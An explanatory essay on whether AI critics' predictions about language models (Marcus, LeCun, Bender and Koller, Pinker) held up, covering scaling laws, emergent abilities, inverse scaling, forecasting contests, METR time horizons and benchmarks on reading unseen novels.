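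Requiring three of the five tasks is sensible. Marcus reasoned that a machine that could do only one or two of them would hardly be general, and the rule keeps one badly worded task from deciding the bet. AI could also win without a body, by managing films and novels plus either the code or the proofs. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system would have to do all three. He called this a clarification, and he probably meant it from the start, since the letter was about general intelligence. But it makes the test harder to pass, and he added it two years after the offer, a change he would have had to negotiate with a real opponent.

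The proofs are the easiest of the five to judge, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line, and a mathematician only has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original. For the code, Marcus chose a standard that professional programmers seldom reach. Testing can find bugs but can't show that none are left, so a sceptic could always ask for another test. The kitchen task has little bearing on whether a bigger GPT-3 would understand people. Marcus told Musk that a household robot would need far more general intelligence than a car does, because every home is different, whereas engineers build roads in much the same way from town to town.

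Marcus ordered the tasks on his list by how hard they are for people, with mathematical proof last. Some of the most striking AI results are now in that area. A task's difficulty for humans therefore seems to be a poor guide to when a machine will manage it, which is a problem for anyone who picks tasks by asking what a normal adult can do easily.

### A pushed table and a bear

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a much bolder prediction on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022. He said it is obvious to everyone that if you push a table, an object on it will move too. But "there's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," so he predicted that a machine trained on text would never learn it, however powerful, even "GPT 5000".

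LeCun's prediction is better than Marcus's because he gave one question with one right answer and ruled out every text-trained model of any size, so a single success would refute him. Chatbots now answer the question correctly. They also cope when the object and the furniture are changed, so neither of his two possible excuses is very good. One is that current models often train on images as well as text, and the other is that the interview transcript is itself a text that explains what happens on the table. LeCun probably assumed wrongly that somebody has to state a fact before a model can learn it. People often write about spilt coffee, trays and moving trains, and a model trained to predict those sentences can learn the regularity without any text that explains it.

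The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had made a related argument in 2020, with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages along an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages, though it has never seen anything they refer to. Then it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It does well with small talk. But when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with only some sticks to hand, the octopus cannot help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller gave the plea about the bear to GPT-2, which did not produce a plan. They also tested GPT-2 on simple sums written out in words.

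GPT-3 could already do sums, and today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. These results weaken Bender and Koller's case less than LeCun's, because their thesis was that nobody can learn meaning from the form of language alone, and the prompts were meant to illustrate it. They can say that the octopus has now read so many messages about bears that it can give good advice without knowing what a bear is. That may be true, but it means the octopus can pass the test that was supposed to reveal its lack of understanding.

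LeCun held to his view about text in a later talk, quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*. He said that a person would need 400,000 years to read what a large model trains on, but that a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has taken in about as much data through the eyes, at roughly a megabyte per second. (The multiplication gives about 58 trillion bytes, which he rounds up to 100 trillion.) He concluded that training on text alone will never lead to human-level intelligence. But the number of bytes can't be all that matters, because most of what the eyes take in from one second to the next is repetition, and children who are blind from birth learn to reason perfectly well.

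Marcus often says that LeCun has come round to his view. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, he recalled that LeCun used to accuse him of fighting a rearguard battle and now made the same points Marcus was making in 2019. They agree that scale is not enough and that machines need world models, but they disagree about where those models should come from. Marcus wants explicit symbols and rules. LeCun told Fridman that he did not know how to make logic-based reasoning compatible with efficient learning. He also dismissed critics who think human designers have to supply the models, arguing that people and animals obviously learn theirs, individually or through evolution.

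LeCun's own proposal is fairly close to what language models already do. He wants machines to learn by predicting, but from video. A language model can represent uncertainty about a missing word by giving a score to each of the perhaps 100,000 words in its dictionary. Nobody can list every possible continuation of a video clip, and LeCun said that researchers had no idea how to represent the possibilities properly. By 2025 he was also asking for persistent memory and the ability to plan, in a talk that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes. If his approach worked, Alexander might say that it had only added a sensor, while LeCun would say that making the sensor useful had taken a new idea. Marcus would still say that the system needed symbols.

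### Marcus's forecasts from GPT-4 onwards

On Christmas Day 2022, a few months before GPT-4 came out, *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4* (Marcus, 2022) made seven predictions about it. Marcus expected to be impressed, and called the new model a "monster" (The Decoder, *ChatGPT is just a taste of a "monster" GPT-4 says Gary Marcus*). But he had heard rumours that its architecture was essentially the same as GPT-3's, so he expected the same underlying fault. His first prediction, in the Communications of the ACM version, was that GPT-4 would be a bull in a china shop. It would still make a significant number of "shake-your-head stupid errors", and nobody would be able to predict exactly when.

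Two years later, in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus wrote that his seven predictions had largely held true of every model released in 2024, not only of GPT-4. The exception was the seventh, that language models would be only part of the solution when AGI eventually arrived. He counted that one as still pending.

Marcus's marking of his first prediction is hard to dispute, since GPT-4 did make stupid errors. But the result is uninformative, because he gave no rate and Alexander had expected errors too. If a model makes half as many mistakes as the one before, "a significant number" can be true of both. Ahead of GPT-5, in *What to expect when you're expecting*, Marcus republished the essay with "GPT-5" in place of "GPT-4" and a few lines trimmed. He acknowledged this at the end, and the reuse was partly meant to show that nothing fundamental had changed. Still, a forecast that fits every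 model can't show how much each one improves on the last. Marcus added that trustworthy AI would need new architectures with explicit knowledge and world models at their core.

Marcus's predictions for 2024 were more informative, because an enthusiast for scaling could have bet against them. At the end of the year, he observed that there were now many models at about the level of GPT-4, that the improvements on it had been incremental, that companies were in a price war, and that OpenAI had released nothing it thought worthy of the name GPT-5. He noted one "possible asterisk" to his record, o3, which OpenAI had announced in December but not yet released. It is a reasoning model, meaning a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out long intermediate steps before it answers. This is a much more developed version of the step-by-step trick that Marcus had dismissed in June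 2022 because of the Sally's cow example.

Marcus predicted with high confidence that AGI would not arrive in 2025. Musk had guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. There is still no general agreement that any system is AGI, so by that standard Marcus was right. He also predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks in a bet he had made with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. In 2024 he had predicted that the trouble OpenAI's video generator Sora had with physics would persist, and he reported that it had.

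Marcus says himself that his diagnosis has hardly changed since 2019, but the kind of evidence he asks for has. The 2029 list sets out achievements that a machine either manages or doesn't. In the forecasts for GPT-4 and GPT-5, he predicts that faults will persist, which is much safer because no complicated system is free of faults.

### Pinker's objection to a single test

Steven Pinker didn't want the science to rest on any one benchmark. His essay on Aaronson's blog gives evidence, apart from trick questions, that human language doesn't work the way GPT-3 does. Hearing children of deaf parents don't learn to speak from radio and television, so children evidently need people and surroundings to make sense of what they hear, whereas GPT-3 needs only text. Small children's talk is also nothing like the output of a half-trained GPT. People use language to express what they intend, and they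 are rather bad at extrapolating text, which is what GPT-3 does.

Pinker's conclusion could hold even if all his predictions about blunders were wrong. He doubted that larger models would stop making the mistakes that Marcus and Davis had found, but said that even if they did stop, it would not show that the human mind is a GPT. That seems right, because a model could match what people do without working the way the mind does.

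Pinker had a different doubt about the engineering question, which is whether the system works. He thinks "general intelligence" is an empty idea, because what counts as intelligent depends on the goal and the surroundings. He expected "just better and better gadgets" rather than an all-purpose machine. He admitted that GPT-3 had already refuted his intuitions about what such a network could do, but he argued that it would not be of much practical use because it had no way to take in or express intentions. He said this was why nobody was using it to answer email or to write articles or legal briefs, except to show off how well it could imitate them. People now use language models for all three. His reason holds up a little better than his examples, since companies made this possible partly by training models to follow instructions, which helps them respond to what the user wants.

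A month later Pinker returned to the subject in comments on a second exchange, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. He wrote that saying what a technology will never do is notoriously foolish, but that extrapolating from what one can imagine is just as foolish. In the 1960s people foresaw nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which are physically possible but very difficult and not worth the trouble. He would have expected AI to drive better than people by the time of the exchange, but he thought that was still years if not decades away. Aaronson replied that the best prototypes already seemed nearly as safe as human drivers, and that regulation and public fear might hold them back for longer than the technology did.

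Aaronson also thought the engineering question had a great advantage over the philosophical ones, because people would know far more about it by the end of the decade. He suggested watching whether larger models formed useful representations of the world, rejected absurd premises, stopped contradicting themselves, and perhaps even produced original mathematical proofs. Of these, models have most clearly managed the proofs, which were the most ambitious item on his list.

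## Forecasting scores instead of naming tasks

Marcus, LeCun and Aaronson all discussed tasks that a model either can or can't do. The third view is that forecasters should predict a number instead, such as the share of questions that next year's best model will get right on a particular benchmark. If a forecaster says 60 per cent and the model gets 75, the forecast was 15 points too low, and nobody has to argue about whether the model really understands the questions. Predicting numbers also lets people who expect broadly the same thing see how much they differ. Marcus and Alexander both expected GPT-4 to make silly mistakes, but they could have compared guesses at how many.

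A forecaster can predict a larger model's score by extending a curve through the results of smaller models, or by asking people who are good at forecasting. Both methods now have a track record.

### A formula for loss

Loss is the easiest thing to predict, because it falls very smoothly as models grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

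L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the trained model's loss, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can be sure how a sentence that begins "My favourite colour is" will end. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having limited training text. The researchers choose the constants A, B, a and b so that the formula fits the measured losses. As N or D grows, its term shrinks towards zero, but each doubling helps less than the one before.

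The constants in the original paper turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points by reading the colours of the dots in one of its graphs, and the published curve did not fit them. The DeepMind team confirmed that its software had stopped searching for the best constants too early. The paper had also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which is enough to inflate the text term by about 13 per cent for a typical amount of text. With the corrected constants, the formula is:

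L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

DeepMind's model Gopher, for example, has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Raising 280 billion to the power 0.3478 gives about 9,579, and dividing 482.01 by that gives 0.050. Raising 300 billion to the power 0.3658 gives about 15,788, and dividing 2085.43 by that gives 0.132. Adding both results to 1.817 gives a loss of 2.000. The table repeats the calculation for other models, with small discrepancies from rounding.

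| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Extra loss from limited size | Extra loss from limited text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.009 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| GPT-3 with 100 times the parameters | 17.5 trillion | 300 billion | 0.012 | 0.132 | 1.961 |
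| GPT-3 with 100 times the parameters and text | 17.5 trillion | 30 trillion | 0.012 | 0.025 | 1.854 |

Gopher was held back far more by too little text than by too few parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that, with the same computation, they should have built a model a quarter of the size and trained it on over four times as much text. They built that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests. This was a real forecast, since Chinchilla was more than four times the size of any model they had used for the fit. It also corrected the forecast from OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, which implied that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times bigger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate, by about 3.2 times each.

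The last two rows of the table are relevant to the GPT-10 prediction, though they extrapolate far beyond the data and assume GPT-3 was trained on DeepMind's text. If engineers kept adding parameters to GPT-3 but still trained it on 300 billion tokens, its loss would never fall below 1.949, only slightly better than Chinchilla's. A GPT-10 that was "just bigger" in this sense would be a poor test of scaling, and defenders of scaling would be right to insist on more text as well.

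The number of parameters is also no longer a good measure of progress. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute. Developers now often train smaller models on far more text per parameter, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

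OpenAI used a curve of this kind to predict GPT-4's final loss, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It made the prediction shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results. The company fitted a simpler formula, based on total computation instead of parameters and text, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It measured the loss on its internal code, which was not in the training data, so contamination was not a problem. GPT-4's loss fell almost exactly on the curve. OpenAI describes the accuracy as high and prints a graph but gives no figure for the error, even though the method's main advantage is that the error can be measured.

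Few people care about the loss on OpenAI's code, so the company also tried to predict a score on HumanEval, a benchmark that tests whether short Python functions written by a model work when run. The pass rate for each problem is the share of the model's attempts that work. OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the pass rate over the problems, reversed the sign, and found that the result shrinks steadily as computation grows.

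Suppose, as a made-up example, that a small model passes 5 per cent of the time, so the negative natural logarithm of its pass rate is 3.0, and that each tenfold increase in computation halves this logarithm. It then falls from 3.0 to 1.5, 0.75 and 0.37, and the pass rate rises from 5 per cent to 22, 47 and 69. The pass rates of small models alone would suggest a very weak programmer, but extending the steady halving predicts a fairly good one at a thousand times the computation.

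OpenAI registered its forecasts before training ended, basing them on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The report's graph shows the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very close. OpenAI says its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. GPT-4 scored 67 per cent on the whole benchmark, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-3.5.

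This is the best evidence for the third view, but it covers less than it seems to. The method extrapolates from the pass rates of small models, so OpenAI restricted it to problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once in a large number of attempts. OpenAI guessed that the same rule holds for harder problems, but it had no way to estimate a pass rate that was practically zero. This is a serious gap for Aaronson's question, because if small models never succeed at a task, there is no pass rate to extrapolate from. The forecast also requires a family of models trained in the same way, which outsiders seldom have.

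### What a lower loss leaves open

A small change in loss can accompany a large change in what a model can do, so forecasting loss is not enough to predict abilities. Loss can be converted into the probability that a model typically assigns to the correct next token. By the corrected formula, this is about 13.5 per cent for Gopher and 13.9 per cent for Chinchilla. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, more than seven points higher than Gopher.

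The lower loss did not help in every subject either. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and equally well in two, but worse in college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and a test of moral judgement. Some of those differences could be chance, since a subject may have only a hundred or so questions. Still, someone who had predicted Chinchilla's loss perfectly would not have known which subjects would improve.

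The same problem affects Gwern's argument that a model can reach the human figure, about 0.7 bits per character, only by understanding what it reads. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla had a loss of 0.667 bits per byte on a large sample of web pages, and in English a byte is nearly always one character. The human figure is a rough estimate from different text, so this doesn't prove that Chinchilla predicted text better than people. But few would say that Chinchilla understood as much as a person. A model that has seen over a trillion tokens knows far more names, quotations and stock phrases than anyone, so it can equal the human average while losing track of who is dead and who knows what. Gwern is probably right that a model must eventually stop making these errors, but we can't tell from its average loss whether it has.

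In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden tried to predict benchmark scores from loss. He used the scores OpenAI had published for eight models of different sizes, up to the full GPT-3. He plotted each model's score against its loss, with zero for random guessing and one for his estimate of the best possible score, and extended the curves to larger models. Scores had risen smoothly as loss fell, and at similar rates, on most of the benchmarks, though not on arithmetic.

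When Google published results for its 540-billion-parameter PaLM model, Finnveden added them to the graph in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, and he later updated it again. Readers can see how far each new dot lies from its curve, which makes this a much better kind of prediction than a list of faults. But the dots are hard to place accurately, because loss depends on the text used to measure it and on how a developer splits that text into tokens. A loss from DeepMind's formula is therefore not on the same scale as one from OpenAI's.

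### Sudden gains

Arithmetic is the standard example of an ability that no smooth curve seemed to predict. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it could not have been predicted by extending the smaller models' scores. Small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of two-digit multiplication and three-digit addition and subtraction, but the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. For LaMDA, a Google model, it rose sharply at 68 billion. Scores on MMLU showed a similar pattern, with models of up to about 10 billion parameters doing no better than guessing.

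Their most instructive case is Word in Context, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one example, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. OpenAI suggested that GPT-3's one-directional design might be the cause, and proposed training a model of the same size that could read text in both directions. The largest PaLM model, which also reads in only one direction, later did clearly better than chance. Marcus claimed that a failure like this calls for a new idea, but in this small, definite case more scale was enough.

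"Beyond the Imitation Game", the paper that introduced BIG-bench, concluded that closing some of the gaps between models and people would take more than scale. Wei and colleagues counted dozens of BIG-bench tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance, but they called these tasks prime candidates for the next sudden gains. The scores alone can't show which view is right, because they can stay flat both on a task that scale will never solve and on one that needs only one more increase in scale.

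Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come mainly from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose a task takes ten steps, the model gets credit only if every step is right, and mistakes at different steps are independent. Moderate improvement at each step then raises the score sharply. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time gets the whole answer right 11 per cent of the time (0.8^10). At 95 per cent per step the score is 60 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is 90 per cent.

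They tested this on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing marking but used many more questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance, though by too little for a short test to detect. On BIG-bench, over 92 per cent of the sudden gains others had identified involved one of two marking rules. One requires the answer to match the correct text exactly, and the other gives full credit if the right option in a multiple-choice question gets the highest probability and none otherwise. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers used a score based on how much probability the model assigns to the right option.

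Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, since a classification task has no long chain of steps in which small errors could build up. They also found that on six BIG-bench tasks the loss was improving while the score was still flat, but said this did not let them predict when the score would start to rise. Quanta Magazine reported similar doubts from other scientists. Schaeffer and colleagues are convincing about arithmetic. Their explanation makes sudden gains less mysterious, but forecasters can use it only if they know the success rate per step and the number of steps.

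All-or-nothing marking is also often appropriate. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Marcus's task of writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code is an extreme case. If every line independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, a model would write the whole program without a bug about once in 22,000 attempts. At 99.99 per cent it would succeed 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.999 per cent it would succeed 90 per cent of the time. Programmers and models test their work and fix mistakes, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a critic could see a model fail such a test for years and conclude that it was making no progress, shortly before it passed.

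*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces a further difficulty in predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability that a model puts on wrong options. Suppose a small model answers a question correctly because it gives the right option 30 per cent and no wrong option more than 25 per cent. A larger model might give the right option 40 per cent but one wrong option 45 per cent, and so answer incorrectly even though it gives the right option more probability than the small model did. To predict the score, one would also have to predict how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale.

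Some jumps may be real. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing marking and looks at several measures that can change gradually, such as word length and vocabulary. These changed abruptly at the same point, which suggests that something inside the models had reorganised. The result is a reason not to dismiss sudden gains altogether, but the models were small, so it has little direct bearing on what the largest models will do.

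Average scores are easier to forecast than scores on single tasks. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) looked at 36 model sizes from 11 families, spanning a factor of 100,000 in computation. Overall performance on BIG-bench and MMLU followed a fairly smooth S-shaped curve as computation increased, presumably because the jumps on individual tasks happen at different sizes and even out. A forecaster can therefore predict with some confidence that a larger model will do better on a broad exam, but with much less confidence how it will do on any one part.

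Researchers are still trying to improve on this. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) takes into account the context that the model receives with the question. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) covers tests in which a model writes its own answer, as in a discussion of a novel. No formula for task scores is yet as widely accepted as Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss.

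### Tasks on which bigger models do worse

A task on which larger models did steadily worse would give a critic of scaling a stronger case, because even the direction of the curve would count against scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that offered money for such tasks and was close to a public version of Aaronson's challenge. Entrants had to supply at least 300 examples and show results on GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the tasks on models that the entrants couldn't use, to rule out quirks of one model family, and paid people to check that the answers marked correct were right.

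The Inverse Scaling Prize received 99 entries and awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000. No entry met the criteria for the five second prizes of $20,000 or the grand prize of $100,000. The winning tasks are easy for people. In one, the model must repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake, and larger models more often correct the mistake. In another, the prompt redefines π as 462 and asks a question that depends on the new value. A third inserts the word "not" into ordinary quiz questions.

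McKenzie and colleagues think several of these failures happen because larger models have learned common patterns so well that they follow them despite conflicting instructions in the prompt. In other tasks, the prompt contains an easier problem that the model solves instead of the intended one, or examples that are correct but misleading. On this account, training a model to predict ordinary text can make it worse at following unusual instructions. This explanation is fairly close to Marcus's complaint about reliance on past examples.

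But many of the trends did not last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models on the eleven tasks and found that performance on six of them fell with size at first and then recovered. With a single worked example in the prompt, none of the tasks still showed a steady decline. GPT-4 reversed the trend on Hindsight Neglect, a task about whether a bet was worth taking. Every example in the task's prompt is a good bet that won or a bad bet that lost, but the final question is about a good bet that lost or a bad bet that won. GPT-4 still corrected the spelling mistake when it should have repeated it, at least in the example that McKenzie and colleagues show. On one prize-winning task, performance improved with size at first and then got worse.

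So a declining curve was no better than a flat one as evidence that larger models would never be able to do a task. The contest was an unusually serious attempt to find such evidence, and it found some real weaknesses but no important task on which larger models reliably kept getting worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) extends the idea to reasoning models, with tasks constructed so that a model becomes less accurate when it does more computation before answering.

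### How human forecasters did

Instead of fitting a curve, one can ask people for forecasts, since people can take into account that researchers may invent something. Epoch AI's review *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* says that everyone calls progress fast but "few people seem to say exactly how fast things have been", though a few contests have exact records.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, commissioned forecasts of several benchmarks through the forecasting company Hypermind. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9 per cent. Its creators had found that scores rose very slowly with model size, and warned that if the trend continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as scale. The forecasters expected 21 per cent in 2023, 31 in 2024 and 52 in 2025, and Steinhardt was astonished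 by their optimism. By the summer of 2022 the best score was already 50.3 per cent, about three years ahead of the forecast (Steinhardt 2022, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*).

The forecasters also expected a score of about 57 per cent on MMLU in 2022, but the result was about 68. Chinchilla had reached 67.5. This result and the previous one were both far outside the range that the forecasters had thought likely. They did better on the other two benchmarks, which tested whether models could recognise deliberately altered images and actions in videos, though neither result was near the middle of their range.

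Part of the MMLU miss may have been technical. A participant commented on *AI forecasting one year in* that Hypermind's website sometimes prevented forecasters from entering a wide enough range. He thought there was a 40 per cent chance that his MMLU forecast would otherwise have covered the result, but he was fairly sure that his MATH forecast would not have. Another comment attributes the MATH miss to the evidence forecasters had, since the only published results at the time came from models that did not write out their reasoning. Google's Minerva, which reached 50.3 per cent, had extra training on mathematical text, wrote out its steps, and chose the most common answer from many solutions. The benchmark's creators were therefore partly right that scale would not be enough, but the necessary improvements were fairly simple and took about a year.

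Steinhardt made his own forecasts in July 2022 and checked them a year later in *AI forecasting two years in*. He also checked forecasts from Hypermind, Metaculus and a tournament that included both AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in general forecasting contests. The experts did quite well this time, whereas after the first year he had thought they underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. Two benchmarks over two years are too little evidence to conclude that either group is better.

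Forecasts of AI can also be too optimistic. An earlier analysis of Metaculus questions found weak signs that the community had expected more progress than occurred, and the community was too optimistic about Alexander's image bet as well. Progress is probably most likely to exceed expectations on benchmarks that many companies are trying to beat.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The June 2026 instalment, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, covers the arrival of AGI as well as near-term scores. Assuming that AGI, demandingly defined, arrives this century, the median expert forecasts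 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. If these forecasters underestimate benchmark progress, their AGI dates may be too late. But benchmarks may also exaggerate how close AGI is, and the panel's record on scores can't show which is true.

### Time horizons and tests that run out

The same panel forecasts a score from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and measures how long skilled people need for each. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. Its 80 per cent horizon is shorter because the model must succeed more often.

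The arithmetic of sudden gains helps to explain this measure. If a model gets 99 per cent of steps right and cannot recover from a mistake, it has a 50 per cent chance of finishing a task of 69 steps and an 80 per cent chance of finishing one of about 22. Halving its error rate doubles both lengths. A steady reduction in errors therefore keeps doubling the horizon, even though it would barely change the model's score on a test of short questions where it already gets 99 per cent. Real tasks are less regular, and good models do recover from some mistakes.

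*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave a 50 per cent horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, although a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) estimated that the 80 per cent horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, which is about sevenfold growth in a year. Extending the 196-day rate would have predicted less than fourfold growth. Forecasters who fit an exponential curve can therefore be wrong by a factor of two within a year if they fit it to the wrong period.

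Unlike a percentage, a time horizon has no maximum, but METR's tasks can only measure horizons up to a certain length. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. The Forecasting Research Institute was collecting its panel's forecasts that spring. Unless METR adds harder tasks, there may be no reliable result to check many of those forecasts against. If it does add them, people will dispute whether the new number measures the same thing.

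Other benchmarks have also become too easy. Forecasts made in 2021 predicted a score of roughly 80 per cent on MATH by 2028, and models passed that level well ahead of time. GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent on MMLU in March 2023, when the best earlier language model had scored about 71, and this left little room for later models to show improvement. BIG-bench failed for a different reason, as OpenAI discovered that parts of it had got into GPT-4's training data and left it out of the reported results. A forecast several years ahead therefore needs a test with questions that stay secret and a maximum score far above what current models reach, and the forecaster should say in advance what will replace the test if models reach the maximum early.

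## Can models answer subtle questions about a novel they have not seen?

To refute Marcus's claim about novels, a model would have to process a whole book and answer questions that go beyond the literal text, without relying on reviews, summaries or essays about the book. GPT-3 could not meet the first condition because it could take in only about 2,000 tokens at once, which is a few pages. A typical recent novel has over 100,000 tokens, and many current models can take in that much at once.

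The ban on outside help is Alexander's reading of Marcus, but the prediction is worth little without it. One example of a question that goes beyond the literal text is why a character lies about where she was born, when the author has scattered the clues over several chapters and never states the reason.

### Why fame spoils the test

Testers can measure how much a model knows about a book from memory by asking questions without supplying the text. Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *PRELUDE*, did this with GPT-4o on samples of roughly 100 questions from older tests. Without the books, GPT-4o scored 80.2 per cent on true-or-false claims about classic novels, where guessing gives 50 per cent, and 77 per cent on a set of multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25 per cent.

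They then supplied the 20 passages most relevant to each question, using the correct answers to find them. GPT-4o scored 73.8 per cent on the classic novels, lower than it had from memory. With so few questions, the drop may be due to chance, but the passages didn't help much. The result was similar on NarrativeQA, a 2018 test in which models answer in their own words. GPT-4o scored 36.1 from memory and 35.9 with passages, while people scored 64.3.

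In *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), Karpinska, Thai and colleagues point out that the novels in NovelQA (2024) are available online, so models have probably trained on them and on what people have written about them. They also think that NovelQA's harder questions are not very deep, since they involve tasks such as counting how many times a character called Bran jumps off and runs.

Changing the names in a well-known novel, the most obvious remedy, doesn't stop a model from recognising it. One earlier test swapped the main names in such novels, but when Karpinska and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from the altered books, it recognised the originals and identified the changes.

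Another remedy is to throw out the questions that models can answer from memory. *RECON* (2026), a test on long case files, put all 1,604 of its questions to three models without the files and dropped the 190 that at least two of them got right. This is easy to do and would work for novels too. But the filter depends on what those three models have memorized, and a later model may have memorized more. It also doesn't remove the advantage a model gets from training on text about the characters and setting, which helps even with questions it couldn't answer from memory alone.

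New books make better tests, but only while they are new. Yu and colleagues object that newer models will inevitably become familiar with any published novel, and a book from 2023 is no longer a safe test for a model trained in 2026. Keeping the questions private keeps them out of the training data, but the model may still have learned who the murderer is from a review. Copyright isn't much protection either. *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) cites a court filing which suggests that Meta may have trained its Llama models on LibGen, a large library of pirated books.

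Testers can also invent the material. If they invent only part of it, as Yu and colleagues did, nobody has published the answers, but a model may still know the original story. A wholly new, unpublished story avoids that problem too, but a novel takes a long time to write.

### True and false claims about recent novels

Karpinska and colleagues combined new books with private questions in a benchmark called NoCha, short for "novel challenge". They recruited 23 people who had already read novels from 2023 or 2024. The benchmark covers 67 books, 63 of them new and four classics. For each book, a reader wrote true statements about the characters or events, paired each with a false statement about the same thing, and explained the difference. This produced 1,001 pairs. The researchers published only questions on classics and kept the rest private.

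The model receives the whole book and one claim from a pair, writes a short explanation, and answers true or false. It judges the other claim separately and gets credit only if both answers are correct, so random guessing earns credit for 25 per cent of pairs.

The NoCha project page gives an example from Robert Jackson Bennett's *The Tainted Cup*, in which somebody finds a "reagents key" in a wooden chest. The true claim is that Nusis, for all her skill, cannot work out what type of portal the key opens, and the false claim is that she can. The human explanation is that the "key" is actually the cure for a poison, so there is no portal to find.

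One of the models rejected the true claim, saying that the key did not come from the chest. It judged the false claim correctly but did not raise the same objection there. It had contradicted itself about a simple fact, and it received no credit under the pair rule. The example also shows a limit of the method, because a model could judge both claims correctly by finding the passage where Nusis fails, without ever noticing that the key is a cure.

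GPT-4o did best, with 55.8 per cent. Claude 3 Opus scored 49.4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 48.1. None of the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did better than guessing. The scores do not all cover the same books, because GPT-4o could process only those that fitted into 128,000 tokens, and the Gemini models refused to answer about half the time, probably for copyright reasons. On the 354 pairs that all six closed models answered, GPT-4o scored 58.2 per cent.

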